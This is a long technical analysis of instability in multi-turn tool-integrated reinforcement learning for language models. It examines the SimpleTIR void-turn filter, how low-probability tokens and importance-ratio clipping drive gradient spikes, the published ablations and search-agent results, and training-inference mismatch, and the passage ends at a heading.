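The two explanations can be tested on improbable tokens in correct solutions. If low probability is harmful in itself, they should also destabilize training. If negative samples do the damage, these tokens should be fairly harmless, because clipping limits the effect of a rising ratio only in successful trajectories. Separating the gradients by outcome would show which explanation is more accurate, but Xue and colleagues didn't publish that breakdown.

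The September paper varies in how strongly it states the cause of the instability. The abstract says that drift from tool feedback "primarily" causes it, the introduction calls low-probability tokens "a core factor", and a later passage calls them the root cause. The evidence best supports the introduction's claim.

The paper was published at the ICLR 2026 conference, according to *Zheng, Xiaosen*, ML Anthology's list of one co-author's publications. An apparently machine-written online summary says Xue and colleagues kept the diagnosis in that version and added results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model with 4 billion parameters. The summary gives that model's scores only with the filter, so it doesn't show whether the model would have collapsed without it.

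### Changing the tool output itself

The most direct test would change only how familiar the tool output is to the policy. The software could generate several wordings of each result and use the policy to compute their probabilities. One run could insert the most probable wording, and a second run the least probable. Both runs would have the same number of turns, similar lengths and the same information from the interpreter. If unfamiliar text starts the drift, the first run should have fewer low-probability tokens in later turns and fewer gradient spikes than the second.

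The September paper contains no such run. The closest it comes is in its setup, where Xue and colleagues left out the special formatting tokens of chat models, which would be unfamiliar to a base model, and introduced each result with the plain words "Code Execution Result:". This should make the tool output a little easier to continue from, but they didn't compare it with the usual format. No rewording would make a 16-digit numerator predictable, and rounding the fraction to 2.14 would do so only by changing what the model learns from the tool.

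A run with several turns and no tool would test whether the number of turns matters more than the interpreter's output. The number of turns would matter more if the model collapsed when it only had to continue its own text.

Xue and colleagues did intervene on a later step by masking the tokens with the lowest probabilities during training, but this didn't stop the instability. They explain that the threshold is hard to tune and that early turns are still wrongly penalized when only a few tokens are masked. Both reasons are plausible, but the second means that low-probability tokens do part of their damage through the reward, not only through the size of their own gradients.

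## How a low-probability token produces a large gradient

Xue and colleagues end their explanation by attributing the gradient spikes to extremely improbable tokens. They support this with a formula for a single token's contribution to the gradient. One factor in the formula depends directly on the token's probability, but it has a small upper limit. The only factor with no fixed upper limit is the importance ratio, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it.

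### The gradient of one token

Yingru Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derived the probability-dependent factor. Li also co-wrote the SimpleTIR paper. The derivation starts from the softmax. If the policy has sampled token $c$, the logarithm of its probability is

$$\log P(c)=z_c-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A small increase in any logit $z_j$ raises the second term by $P(j)$ times that increase. The first term changes only when $j$ is the sampled token. The gradient therefore has one entry for each token in the vocabulary:

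$$\frac{\partial \log P(c)}{\partial z_j}=\begin{cases}1-P(c) & \text{if } j=c\\ -P(j) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To make $c$ more likely, an update raises its logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. The entries add up to zero. To get the norm, square the entries, add them and take the square root. Since $(1-P(c))^2=1-2P(c)+P(c)^2$, the result is

$$\|\nabla_z\log P(c)\|_2=\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_j P(j)^2}$$

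The sum at the end is the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. It is 1 when the policy puts all its probability on one token, and 1/1,000 when it spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens.

| Probability of the sampled token | Rest of the distribution | Calculation | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 on one other token | √(1 − 1.8 + 0.82) | 0.14 |
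| 0.001 | 0.999 on one other token | √(1 − 0.002 + 0.998) | 1.41 |
| 0.001 | Even over 1,000 tokens in all | √(1 − 0.002 + 0.001) | 1.00 |

The improbable token produces a gradient seven to ten times as large as the probable one. The gradient is largest when the policy assigned most of its probability to a single other token, because the update then also has to lower that token's probability.

For a given $P(c)$, the norm is largest when all the remaining probability sits on one other token. It then equals √2 × (1 − P(c)), so it never exceeds √2, or about 1.41. The norm can come close to this limit for a token with a probability of 0.001, and can reach 1.27 for one with a probability of 0.1. Lowering the probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion therefore barely raises the maximum norm.

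When a policy is confident, the improbable tokens it occasionally samples account for nearly all of the expected squared gradient norm. This expected value is 1 minus the collision probability, as *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) also derives, and it is only 0.002 in the second row of the table. The policy in that row samples the improbable token about once in a thousand draws, but that token contributes 99.9 percent of the expected value.

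Xue and colleagues therefore treat this factor as a source of sustained high gradients. The gradient norm should normally shrink as the policy becomes more confident, but a steady supply of improbable tokens can keep it high. A sudden spike is different, because this factor has a ceiling. If every token in a batch were like the one in the first row, replacing them all with the worst possible token would increase the factor only tenfold. A more confident policy would start lower and could see a larger relative rise, but the ceiling would be the same.

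### What the proposition adds

The SimpleTIR formula, Proposition 3.1, puts this norm into the full training objective. For token $c$ at position $t$ of trajectory $i$, it gives

$$\|\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal J\|_2=\frac{m_{i,t}}{N_i}\cdot\rho_{i,t}\cdot g_{i,t}\cdot|\hat A_i|\cdot\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_j P(j)^2}$$

The factors are as follows:

- $m_{i,t}/N_i$ is the loss mask divided by the number of tokens the policy wrote, so a token in a long trajectory counts for less than one in a short trajectory.
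- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio. It appears because the old probability in its denominator is a fixed number, so the gradient of the ratio equals the ratio times the gradient of the log-probability.
- $g_{i,t}$ is a gate. It is 0 when ratio clipping has switched the token off and 1 otherwise.
- $|\hat A_i|$ is the size of the advantage.
- The square root is the norm derived above.

The proposition leaves out the average over the group, which divides every token's contribution by the same number and so doesn't affect the comparison.

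Every factor except the ratio has a fixed limit in this setting. Xue and colleagues sample 16 trajectories per question, so with right-or-wrong rewards the advantage is at most √15 (about 3.87) in absolute value, which it reaches when exactly one trajectory succeeds or exactly one fails. The mask and the gate are at most 1, and dividing by $N_i$ averages over a trajectory's tokens. Without the ratio, even a trajectory made entirely of nonsense would therefore have limited weight.

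### An uncapped ratio

A token's new probability can't exceed 1, so its ratio can't exceed 1 divided by its old probability. The maximum is about 1.11 for a token that started at 0.9 and a million for one that started at 0.000001.

The importance ratio of a rare token also changes more for the same change in the logits. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.9 raises its probability to 0.96, a ratio of 1.07, while adding 1 to the logit of a very rare token gives a ratio of about 2.72. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that importance ratios vary more for low-probability tokens.

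Suppose the policy sampled a token with a probability of 0.000001 in a failed attempt at the tetrahedron problem, where the advantage was −0.58. Updates on other tokens then raise its probability to 0.0001. The token is still very unlikely, but its ratio is 100. The objective uses the unclipped product, −58, because it is smaller than the clipped product, −0.74, so the gate stays open and the token's gradient carries a weight of 100. Since the square-root factor is 1.41, the token's gradient is about 1,000 times as large as that of a token from the first row of the table in the same trajectory with a ratio of 1.

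In a successful attempt with an advantage of +1.73, the objective would take the smaller of 173 and about 2.2. That value doesn't change when the token's probability changes slightly, so its gradient is zero. The token stopped contributing to the gradient as soon as its probability passed 0.00000128. *DAPO*, in the documentation for the training library Swift, describes this as a drawback for exploration, because the probability of a rare but useful token can rise only a little per batch. The DAPO method, a variant of GRPO, therefore raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, the value Xue and colleagues use.

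| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.28 | Ratio above 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Gradient stays on, with a low weight | Gradient stays on | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Gradient stays on | Gradient stays on and grows with the ratio |

Clipping is asymmetric because it is meant to stop an update from pushing a change further once it has gone far enough. A token in a failed trajectory that has become more probable has moved in the wrong direction and still needs correcting, so its update is not clipped, and the weight on that update has no upper limit.

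*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) identifies the same gap and argues that GRPO is more exposed to it than PPO. PPO estimates an advantage for each token, so a useful token should rarely get a large negative one. This is more likely in GRPO because every token in a trajectory shares the same advantage.

Xue and colleagues write that even a small update can make the ratio of a very improbable token explode. A hundredfold rise can add less than 0.0001 to the token's probability, but it still requires a large shift in the policy, because the token's logit must gain about 4.6 relative to the rest of the distribution. A rise to the 1.28 limit requires a gain of only 0.25. The token's own gradient also pushes its probability down, so the rise has to come from other tokens through the parameters they share.

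Xue and colleagues don't report the distribution of ratios, so it is unclear whether ratios near 100 occurred in the collapsing runs. Evidence from other settings shows only that ratios can leave the clipping range. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot with clipping limits of 0.9 and 1.1 and measured ratios from 0.007 to 4.48. That experiment used a much smaller network to choose movements, so its results are a weak guide to language models.

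Every ratio should be 1 at the first update on a new batch, so a drifting ratio could cause a spike only in later updates. Xue and colleagues divide each batch of 512 into mini-batches of 128 and make four passes, so this could happen in any of the last 15 of their 16 updates. If a run makes only one update per batch and its gradients still explode, a drifting ratio can't be the reason unless something other than the updates makes its two probabilities differ.

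### Dual-clip

The gap on the negative side was known long before anyone trained language models to use tools. In October 2019, *Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics* described how a large ratio combined with a negative advantage destabilises training, and added an upper limit. Two months later, *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu et al., 2019) introduced the version now called dual-clip, which was used at Tencent to train an agent to play the video game Honor of Kings. The large distributed training system learned from games played by many different versions of the policy, so ratios could be very large.

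For negative advantages, dual-clip adds a floor to the usual objective:

$$\max\Big(\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A\big),\ c_{\text{dual}}\hat A\Big)$$

The constant $c_{\text{dual}}$ is greater than 1. With a value of 3, the term for the token with a ratio of 100 changes from −58 to 3 × −0.58, or about −1.7. Because this floor is constant, the token's gradient is zero. Dual-clip therefore drops every token with a negative advantage and a ratio above 3, rather than reducing its weight to 3, so the largest weight that remains is 3.

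It isn't clear whether the SimpleTIR runs used dual-clip. The objective that Xue and colleagues print doesn't have dual-clip's extra floor, and neither their list of settings nor the example commands released with their code set a constant for it. But the code builds on the training library verl, whose documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* describes dual-clip and gives a default constant of 3.0. The runs could have used that default without anyone listing it.

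If they did, the uncapped ratio can't explain the spikes in their training curves, because a token with a ratio of 100 would have contributed nothing. Xue and colleagues also tried masking the tokens with the highest importance ratios, and training remained unstable. Even with a poorly tuned threshold, this should have helped a good deal if high ratios were the main problem, so while they may cause spikes, they haven't been shown to have caused these.

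### From logits to parameters

The proposition describes the gradient with respect to the logits at one position, but a training curve shows the norm of the gradient with respect to all the model's parameters, summed over every token in the batch. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each parameter, relates the two gradients.

*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) writes the logits as $z=Wh$, where $h$ is the vector that the rest of the network produces at that position and $W$ is the last layer's weight matrix. The size of the gradient for $W$ is the size of the logit gradient times the length of $h$, so a larger logit gradient produces a larger gradient for $W$ unless $h$ is shorter. For an earlier layer, the effect depends on every layer between it and the logits.

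Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to those layers in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*. They assume that each layer can stretch or shrink a gradient only within fixed limits. The size of the gradient at any layer's activations (the numbers it passes on) then lies between two multiples of 1 − P(c). These bounds can be loose because the limits multiply from layer to layer. If each of 28 layers could scale a gradient by anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the upper bound would be about 275 times the lower one from the scaling alone. Bounds that far apart allow a probable token to have a larger gradient than an improbable one.

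Their measurements are more convincing than the bound. They trained a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles, sorted the tokens into four groups by probability, and found that the full parameter gradient was roughly proportional to 1 − P(c). When they updated the model using only tokens with probabilities below 0.25, all token probabilities changed much as they do in a normal update. Probabilities above 0.75 changed more in this update than in one using only the tokens in that range.

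Improbable tokens can interfere with learning elsewhere in the text. In the normal update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a probability above 0.75 in successful answers became more probable, although the objective was supposed to raise all of them. Giving improbable tokens less weight improved a 3-billion-parameter model's results on the puzzles by 35.9 percent.

But Yang and colleagues studied inefficient training rather than collapse, and their puzzles involved no tools. Low-probability tokens can dominate the gradient while the model keeps learning, so their dominance alone doesn't explain why multi-turn runs fail.

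Reusing a batch can reverse the pattern. In GRPO training on mathematics, *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* found that low-probability tokens had much larger gradients when the current policy was close to the sampling policy. As the two policies moved apart, clipping removed the gradients of more low-probability tokens, and high-probability tokens dominated. This fits the table above, where a large change in probability removes a token's gradient in two of the four cases. Spikes are still possible, because a few tokens in failed trajectories could have very large weights even when most low-probability tokens have zero weight.

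The gradient norm can also grow without any extreme ratio if many tokens' gradients point in the same direction, which repetitive or similarly garbled text could cause. The sum of 1,000 parameter gradients of equal size is 1,000 times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only about 32 times as long if their directions are unrelated. The proposition doesn't cover this effect because it treats each token separately.

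### Capping the gradient norm

Xue and colleagues cap the gradient norm at 1, a value that also appears in the example settings in verl's *Config Explanation*. This cap reduces the size of a gradient spike without changing its direction.

Suppose a few improbable tokens contribute a gradient with a norm of 50, and the rest of the batch contributes one with a norm of 0.5 at a right angle to it. The combined norm is just over 50, so clipping it to 1 divides the whole gradient by about 50. This reduces the norm of the improbable tokens' contribution to almost exactly 1 and that of the rest of the batch to 0.01. The direction of the clipped gradient differs by only about half a degree from that of the improbable tokens' gradient alone.

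An occasional spike of this kind mostly wastes a batch. When spikes recur, as in the naive multi-turn run, they can greatly slow ordinary learning, and the improbable tokens still determine the direction of each clipped step. When the advantage is negative, the update makes the sampled token less likely and shifts probability to other tokens, mainly those that were already probable. This may be harmless or even useful in the garbled context where the token occurred, but it could also affect the model's ordinary text, which depends on the same parameters. Yang and colleagues' experiment shows that updates on improbable tokens can considerably change the probabilities of other tokens.

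A lower cap wouldn't help the ordinary tokens, because it would shrink their contribution along with everything else. To restore their share of the gradient, the trainer has to remove or reduce the dominant contributions before adding all the contributions together.

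## September 2025: filtering out trajectories with void turns

Xue and colleagues proposed a filter called SimpleTIR that removes whole trajectories before the trainer adds up their gradients. The filter ignores token probabilities and depends only on what each turn contains:

1. Sample a group of trajectories for each question, as usual.
2. Check every turn for a complete code block or a final answer. A turn with neither is a void turn.
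3. If a trajectory contains even one void turn, set the loss mask to 0 for all of its tokens.
4. Update the policy on the remaining trajectories.

In the notation of the training objective, the filter replaces the mask $m_{i,t}$ with

$$m'_{i,t}=m_{i,t}\prod_k v_{i,k}$$

where $v_{i,k}$ is 1 if turn $k$ of trajectory $i$ contains a complete code block or a final answer, and 0 otherwise. A single void turn makes the product zero. The mask is a factor in every token's gradient, so a token in a filtered trajectory contributes nothing, however large its importance ratio.

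The policy can answer by boxing a number or by calling a function named final_answer in its program. The training software adds this function to every program, so the policy can finish an easy problem in one turn. A turn with a complete code block passes the check even if the program crashes.

### Void turns as a sign of drift

Xue and colleagues list partial code, repetitive text and responses that end too soon as typical void turns. A response ends too soon when the policy samples the end-of-sequence token before finishing its program or argument.

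Early stopping is a plausible sign of drift because the policy can stop at any position, so a small absolute increase in the probability of stopping at each one can produce many void turns. Suppose the end-of-sequence token has a probability of 1 in 100,000 at each position where stopping would be premature. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of stopping early is about 1 percent. If a more random policy raises the probability at each position to 1 in 1,000, that chance rises to 63 percent.

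Xue and colleagues chose this criterion after noticing that a void turn came just before the nonsense in the four-turn trajectory they plotted. They add that void turns are rare in successful trajectories but common in abnormal ones, though they give no counts for either group. If so, the filter discards few successful trajectories.

Causes other than drift can also produce void turns. A base model at the start of training may not have learned the required format, and long but sensible reasoning may reach the token limit before the model gives an answer. The filter removes these trajectories too, so an improvement in training doesn't by itself show that tool output caused the problem.

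The filter can also miss drift. In the response about the eight circles, the model's language was already deteriorating when it wrote its program, but the turn passed the check because it contained a complete code block. If the model had boxed a number in the next turn, the whole trajectory would have stayed in the loss.

### The penalty on early turns

Xue and colleagues also designed the filter to keep sound early turns from being penalised for later failures, a problem they call misaligned credit assignment. These penalties push the policy towards single-turn answers, because a policy that answers in its first turn has no later turns that could collapse.

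Suppose that immediate answers to some problem are right 30 percent of the time. Half of the attempts that begin with a program collapse in later turns and fail, and the other half are right 50 percent of the time. The overall success rate of attempts that begin with a program is 25 percent, so ordinary training favours the immediate answer. If the filter removes the collapsed attempts, the success rate of those that remain is 50 percent, so training favours the program.

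For the current policy, starting with a program does lead to fewer correct answers, so ordinary training correctly discourages it. The filter in effect rewards success among only the trajectories that stay well formed. This helps if the policy later learns to avoid collapsing, but otherwise it trains the policy to prefer the option that succeeds less often.

The filter also solves only part of the credit assignment problem. If a trajectory has five well-formed turns but an arithmetic mistake in the last one, it contains no void turn, so the filter keeps it and its sound early turns still receive the penalty.

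Later evidence suggests that such penalties are common. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied search agents and counted a penalised step as likely correct if successful attempts at the same question had also retrieved every document it returned. By this measure, 43.97 percent of the penalised intermediate steps in their 7-billion-parameter model were likely correct, and the problem was more common in early rounds. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes the same problem for tool calls that run successfully in trajectories that fail.

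### Whether void trajectories count in the average

When the trainer removes a trajectory from the loss, it can still include that trajectory's reward in the group's mean and standard deviation, or it can exclude it. Suppose that of eight attempts at the tetrahedron problem, two are correct, three are wrong but well formed, and three contain a void turn. Correct attempts earn 1 and the others earn 0.

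If the void attempts stay in the calculation, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, the same as without the filter. If the trainer removes them first, five attempts remain, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.490.

| | Each correct attempt | Each wrong attempt | Each void attempt | Sum of positive advantages | Sum of negative advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +3.46 | −3.46 |
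| Filter, void attempts kept in the average | +1.73 | −0.58 | Masked | +3.46 | −1.73 |
| Filter, void attempts removed first | +1.22 | −0.82 | Masked | +2.45 | −2.45 |

Keeping the void attempts in the average halves the total negative weight in this group and leaves the positive weight unchanged. Removing them before averaging keeps the positive and negative totals equal and increases the penalty on each remaining wrong attempt.

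The choice also affects how strongly training discourages void turns. A simplified model treats the eight attempts as equally likely options in a softmax. Without the filter, an update of unit size lowers each void attempt's logit by 0.58. With the filter, if the average still includes the void attempts, the correct attempts gain more than the wrong ones lose, which lowers each void attempt's logit by about 0.22. If the trainer removes the void attempts before computing the average, the gains and losses cancel and the void attempts' logits don't change.

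The difference is largest when every well-formed attempt is correct. With two correct and six void attempts, each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 if the trainer includes the void ones in the average. If the trainer removes the void attempts before averaging, the remaining rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

The SimpleTIR paper doesn't make clear whether its results used advantages computed with or without the void trajectories. Xue and colleagues write that they mask the policy loss of the whole trajectory, "removing it from the batch before the GRPO update". Masking the loss suggests that void trajectories still count toward the advantages, but removing them from the batch could mean that they are gone before the trainer computes advantages. The filter's switch in their code is called `mask_void_turns`, which fits the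 first reading slightly better but doesn't establish the order of the calculations. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) state explicitly that they keep void trajectories when computing advantages and mask them only in the loss.

### The ablations

Xue and colleagues trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models on two public collections of mathematics problems, with 16 trajectories per question. Training began with limits of five turns and about 16,000 tokens per response. When the average response length stopped growing, they raised the limits to ten turns and 24,000 tokens.

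To find out which parts of the method mattered, they compared five ways of training the 7-billion-parameter model. The table below gives each run's best score within 1,000 updates, because the runs without the filter were unstable. Scores are percentages on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME24) and MATH500, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Training run | AIME24 | MATH500 |
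|---|---|---|
| Void-turn filter | 50.5 | 88.4 |
| Naive multi-turn training | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Masking the lowest token probabilities | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Masking the highest importance ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stopping at a void turn, without filtering | 26.1 | 77.3 |

The filter's lead is large, and it was probably larger by the end of training, because reporting each run's best score favours runs that peak and then collapse. The differences among the other four runs are much weaker evidence. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 2.5-point gap between naive training and low-probability masking is less than one problem, and Xue and colleagues don't report repeated runs that would show how much scores vary by chance.

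It is also unclear whether the four weaker runs received the later increase to ten turns. This probably matters little for AIME24, where Xue and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the extra turns, but it could explain some of the gap on MATH500, where scores rose with the number of turns.

### What the ablations can separate

The weak results of the two masks count against an explanation based only on large gradients. Xue and colleagues attribute these results to thresholds that are hard to tune and to the credit assignment problem, which the masks don't solve.

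The thresholds are a reasonable concern, because an improbable token can start a good idea as well as nonsense. A strict threshold removes both, while a lenient one keeps much of the garbled text, since many of its tokens may be only moderately improbable.

The argument about credit depends on what the runs masked, which Xue and colleagues describe inconsistently. Where they report the scores, they say they masked individual tokens. Elsewhere they describe filtering out trajectories, including those with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is on average. If they masked only tokens, the early turns of a failed attempt still received the full penalty, and misplaced credit can explain the poor result. If they masked whole trajectories, the early turns were protected too, and the failure would suggest that void turns are a better sign of harmful trajectories than low probability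 is.

The run that stopped at void turns is better evidence for the credit explanation. Stopping there keeps the policy from reading its own unfinished text and continuing into nonsense, so it should remove many of the most improbable tokens. Yet the AIME24 score rose only to 26.1. Xue and colleagues attribute the limited gain to credit assignment, because a trajectory with a void turn hardly ever ends in a correct answer, so its early turns still receive a penalty.

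This run doesn't rule out the gradient explanation, however, because the void turn itself stays in the loss with a negative advantage. A premature end-of-sequence token may be very improbable, and a negative advantage is the case in which ordinary clipping leaves the importance ratio without an upper limit. The full filter removes both the penalty on the early turns and the gradients of the void turn, so comparing the two runs can't show which removal mattered. Two further runs could separate them:

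| | Void turn stays in the loss | Void turn masked |
|---|---|---|
| Early turns stay in the loss | 26.1 (stopping without filtering) | Not reported |
| Early turns masked | Not reported | 50.5 (full filter) |

If large gradients from the void turn are the main problem, masking only that turn should recover most of the filter's benefit. If misplaced credit matters more, masking only the early turns should recover most of it instead.

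The filter could also help just by reducing the number of penalties. Void trajectories almost always fail, so removing them mostly removes negative advantages. In the example with eight attempts, this could halve the negative weight. Discarding an equal number of failed trajectories at random would test this explanation. If that run were also stable, void turns would be useful mainly as a convenient way to find failures, and less as a sign of drift. This explanation fits the conference abstract by Xue and colleagues, which attributes the instability to harmful negative samples.

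### Scores against other training recipes

The unfiltered run, which uses naive multi-turn training, is a weak baseline by the standards of 2025. In the comparison by Xue and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter ZeroTIR model, also trained without the void-turn filter, scores 39.6 percent on AIME24. That is nearly twice the unfiltered run's score, but well below the 50.5 percent reached with the filter. Zero RL with tools can therefore work without the filter, at least with ZeroTIR's other precautions and when most solutions run only one program.

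On MATH500, the filtered model scores 88.4 percent and ZeroTIR scores 80.2 percent. On AIME24, the filtered model also outscores two systems that started from models specialised in mathematics, ToRL (40.2 percent) and the recipe by Bai and colleagues (42.3 percent). These scores come from different papers with different training data, so they can't show how much of the lead is due to the filter.

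At 32 billion parameters, the filtered model scores 59.9 percent on AIME24, 49.2 percent on AIME25 and 92.9 percent on MATH500. ReTool, which begins with supervised training, scores higher on AIME24, at 67.0 percent, and almost the same on AIME25, at 49.3 percent.

Xue and colleagues argue that Zero RL instead preserves variety. Among correct solutions, 46.5 percent of their model's used separate programs for different parts of a problem, compared with 18.9 percent of ReTool's. Both models usually checked their results, in 86.0 and 82.4 percent of correct solutions respectively. Another language model counted these patterns, as with the figures for error correction.

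Qwen3-4B-Base trained with this filtering scored 48.1 percent on AIME24 and 90.0 percent on MATH500, according to the summary of the conference version of Xue and colleagues' paper. If these figures are right, the method also works on a newer model with fewer parameters.

### Discarded samples and missing penalties

The trainer still has to generate every trajectory that the filter discards and run its programs. *RTPO* (2026), which proposes a rival method, calls the filter effective and easy to add but says it discards a considerable share of the data. Xue and colleagues don't report that share, but their settings list 1,280 sampled responses per update and a training batch of 512. If both figures count responses, the trainer could discard up to 60 percent of what it samples, for void turns or for other reasons.

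Harder problems probably produce more void turns, so the filter may remove most of the data from the problems where the policy has most to learn.

The filter also does not directly penalize void turns. A well-formed wrong answer receives a negative advantage, while a failed attempt with a void turn contributes nothing to the update. Xue and colleagues also used no separate reward for correct format. Only the successful attempts can therefore discourage void turns, and how strongly they do so depends on how the trainer computes the average.

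Other teams penalise malformed or unfinished attempts. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a reward of −0.1 to any turn with an invalid tool call and to a first turn without any tool call. This penalty targets the specific turn that went wrong, but it keeps the malformed text in the loss, so it doesn't protect training from that text's gradients as the filter does.

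*Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) is stricter with agents that search through long records. A trajectory that reaches the turn limit without an answer receives a reward of −1, while a completely wrong answer receives 0. This encourages the agent to answer, even if it has to guess. But the penalty applies to the whole trajectory, so it can also discourage useful early searches, the harm that Xue and colleagues were trying to prevent.

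### Search agents in 2026

The definition of a void turn assumes that every useful turn ends in code or an answer. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may not suit other kinds of task, and *RTPO* names web search as a case where it is hard to apply. One could adapt the rule to search by accepting a complete query in place of a complete code block. Applied literally, though, the rule would still discard every trajectory containing a turn that only plans or compares sources, and some agents may need such turns.

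Zeng and colleagues changed the definition when they trained agents based on Qwen3 to search the web and read pages. They call a trajectory void if it reaches the token or turn limit without a valid answer, which happened in about 10 to 15 percent of their trajectories. If the agent makes an invalid tool call, the software stops generation at once and penalizes the trajectory. The mask therefore applies only to attempts that reached a limit without a valid answer, and the policy still learns the tool-call format.

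Zeng and colleagues' agents improved on earlier systems by up to 6.0 percent. It is hard to tell how much the mask contributed, because they also introduced a new way of producing examples for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Their work shows that the idea spread to search, in a form that no longer depends on individual turns.

Wu and colleagues tested the filter more directly. They trained three models to answer questions that require several searches, using the same data and retrieval system for each method. They recorded when each run collapsed and measured performance on seven question-answering datasets with the F1 score, which measures word overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

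| Model | Collapse with standard GRPO | Collapse with the SimpleTIR filter | Average F1, standard GRPO | Average F1, SimpleTIR filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Step 58 of 205 | Step 65 of 205 | 49.15 | 49.55 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Step 292 of 410 | Step 310 of 410 | 49.64 | 48.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Step 40 of 205 | Step 54 of 205 | 44.75 | 46.20 |

The filter delayed collapse by 7 to 18 steps but never prevented it, and average scores hardly changed. Wu and colleagues compared it with their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. Still, the contrast with the mathematics results is striking because a search agent also reads outside text after nearly every turn.

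Their own method leaves failed trajectories in the loss and changes the advantages. It reduces the penalty on searches that found the same documents as successful attempts, and it increases the positive advantages on final answers until they balance the negative ones. As a smaller change, it excludes from the loss the marker that opens the model's reasoning. None of the three models collapsed with this method, and the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 rose to 56.70.

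Wu and colleagues found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of standard training. They suspect that the policy moves away from coherent language because training repeatedly penalises coherent attempts that end in a wrong answer. The void-turn filter leaves those attempts in the loss. If penalising them is the main cause of collapse in search, the filter would delay collapse only slightly, as it did here, even if it removed every void trajectory.

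## September 2025 to autumn 2026: disagreement between sampling and training software

GRPO's objective assumes that, at the first update on a batch, the policy being trained is identical to the one that generated the text. But an inference engine built for speed, such as vLLM, samples the text, while a separate training engine, such as FSDP, computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they give slightly different probabilities to the same token, a difference called the training-inference mismatch.

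Most of the disagreement comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the sum, and the sampling and training software order their calculations differently. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts, because a tiny difference can change which experts process the token.

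*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learval via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The inference engine generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". In the training engine, the most likely continuation after "states" was a colon and a blank line, with a probability of 0.56. At most other positions, the two engines gave almost the same probabilities. Over a whole training run with a smaller model, the average difference was also small, but for a few tokens the log probabilities differed by about 1, so one engine's probability was about 2.7 times the other's.

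Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the gap between vLLM and FSDP in August 2025. They pointed out that the gap makes training off-policy (the model learns from text sampled by a different policy) even when the trainer makes only one update per batch.

### Four failed runs with tools

A month later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) connected the mismatch to tool use in *When Speed Kills Stability*, a post about work at ByteDance. The group, which included SimpleTIR co-author Yingru Li, was training Qwen3-14B-Base to reason with tools over several turns. In four of its GRPO runs, which used 1,024 trajectories per step (16 for each of 64 questions), the gradient norm suddenly exploded after a period of stable learning, and the model collapsed. The standard fixes they tried didn't help.

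Some on-policy runs, which made one update per batch, failed, as did some off-policy runs, which made four updates per batch using mini-batches of 256. The missing upper limit on the importance ratio can't have caused the explosion in the on-policy runs, because the training engine computes both probabilities in the ratio before any weights change, so every ratio is 1.

The one exception is that some trainers skip the second calculation and take the old probability from the inference engine. The ratio then compares probabilities from two engines, so it can differ from 1 even at the first update.

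When every ratio is 1, the other factors in the SimpleTIR formula are all bounded, including the one that depends on the token's probability. The mismatch affects which tokens appear in the batch and how often, without changing those bounds, so any damage probably builds up over many slightly wrong updates. The explosion could then come from the network's layers amplifying the logit gradients, or from many tokens pushing the parameters in the same direction.

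Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe what goes wrong in each update. Let $p$ be the training engine's distribution over the next token and $q$ the inference engine's. If the text came from $p$, the gradient of the log probability would average zero, because probabilities always add up to 1. For text from $q$, the average is

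$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\nabla_\theta\log p]=-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The update contains this term multiplied by the average advantage of attempts that continue from the same context. Where attempts usually succeed, it pulls $p$ towards $q$. Where they usually fail, it pushes $p$ away from $q$, so the disagreement grows. This could matter for multi-turn tool use, because a confused turn leaves a context from which few attempts recover.

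### The proposed link to tool output

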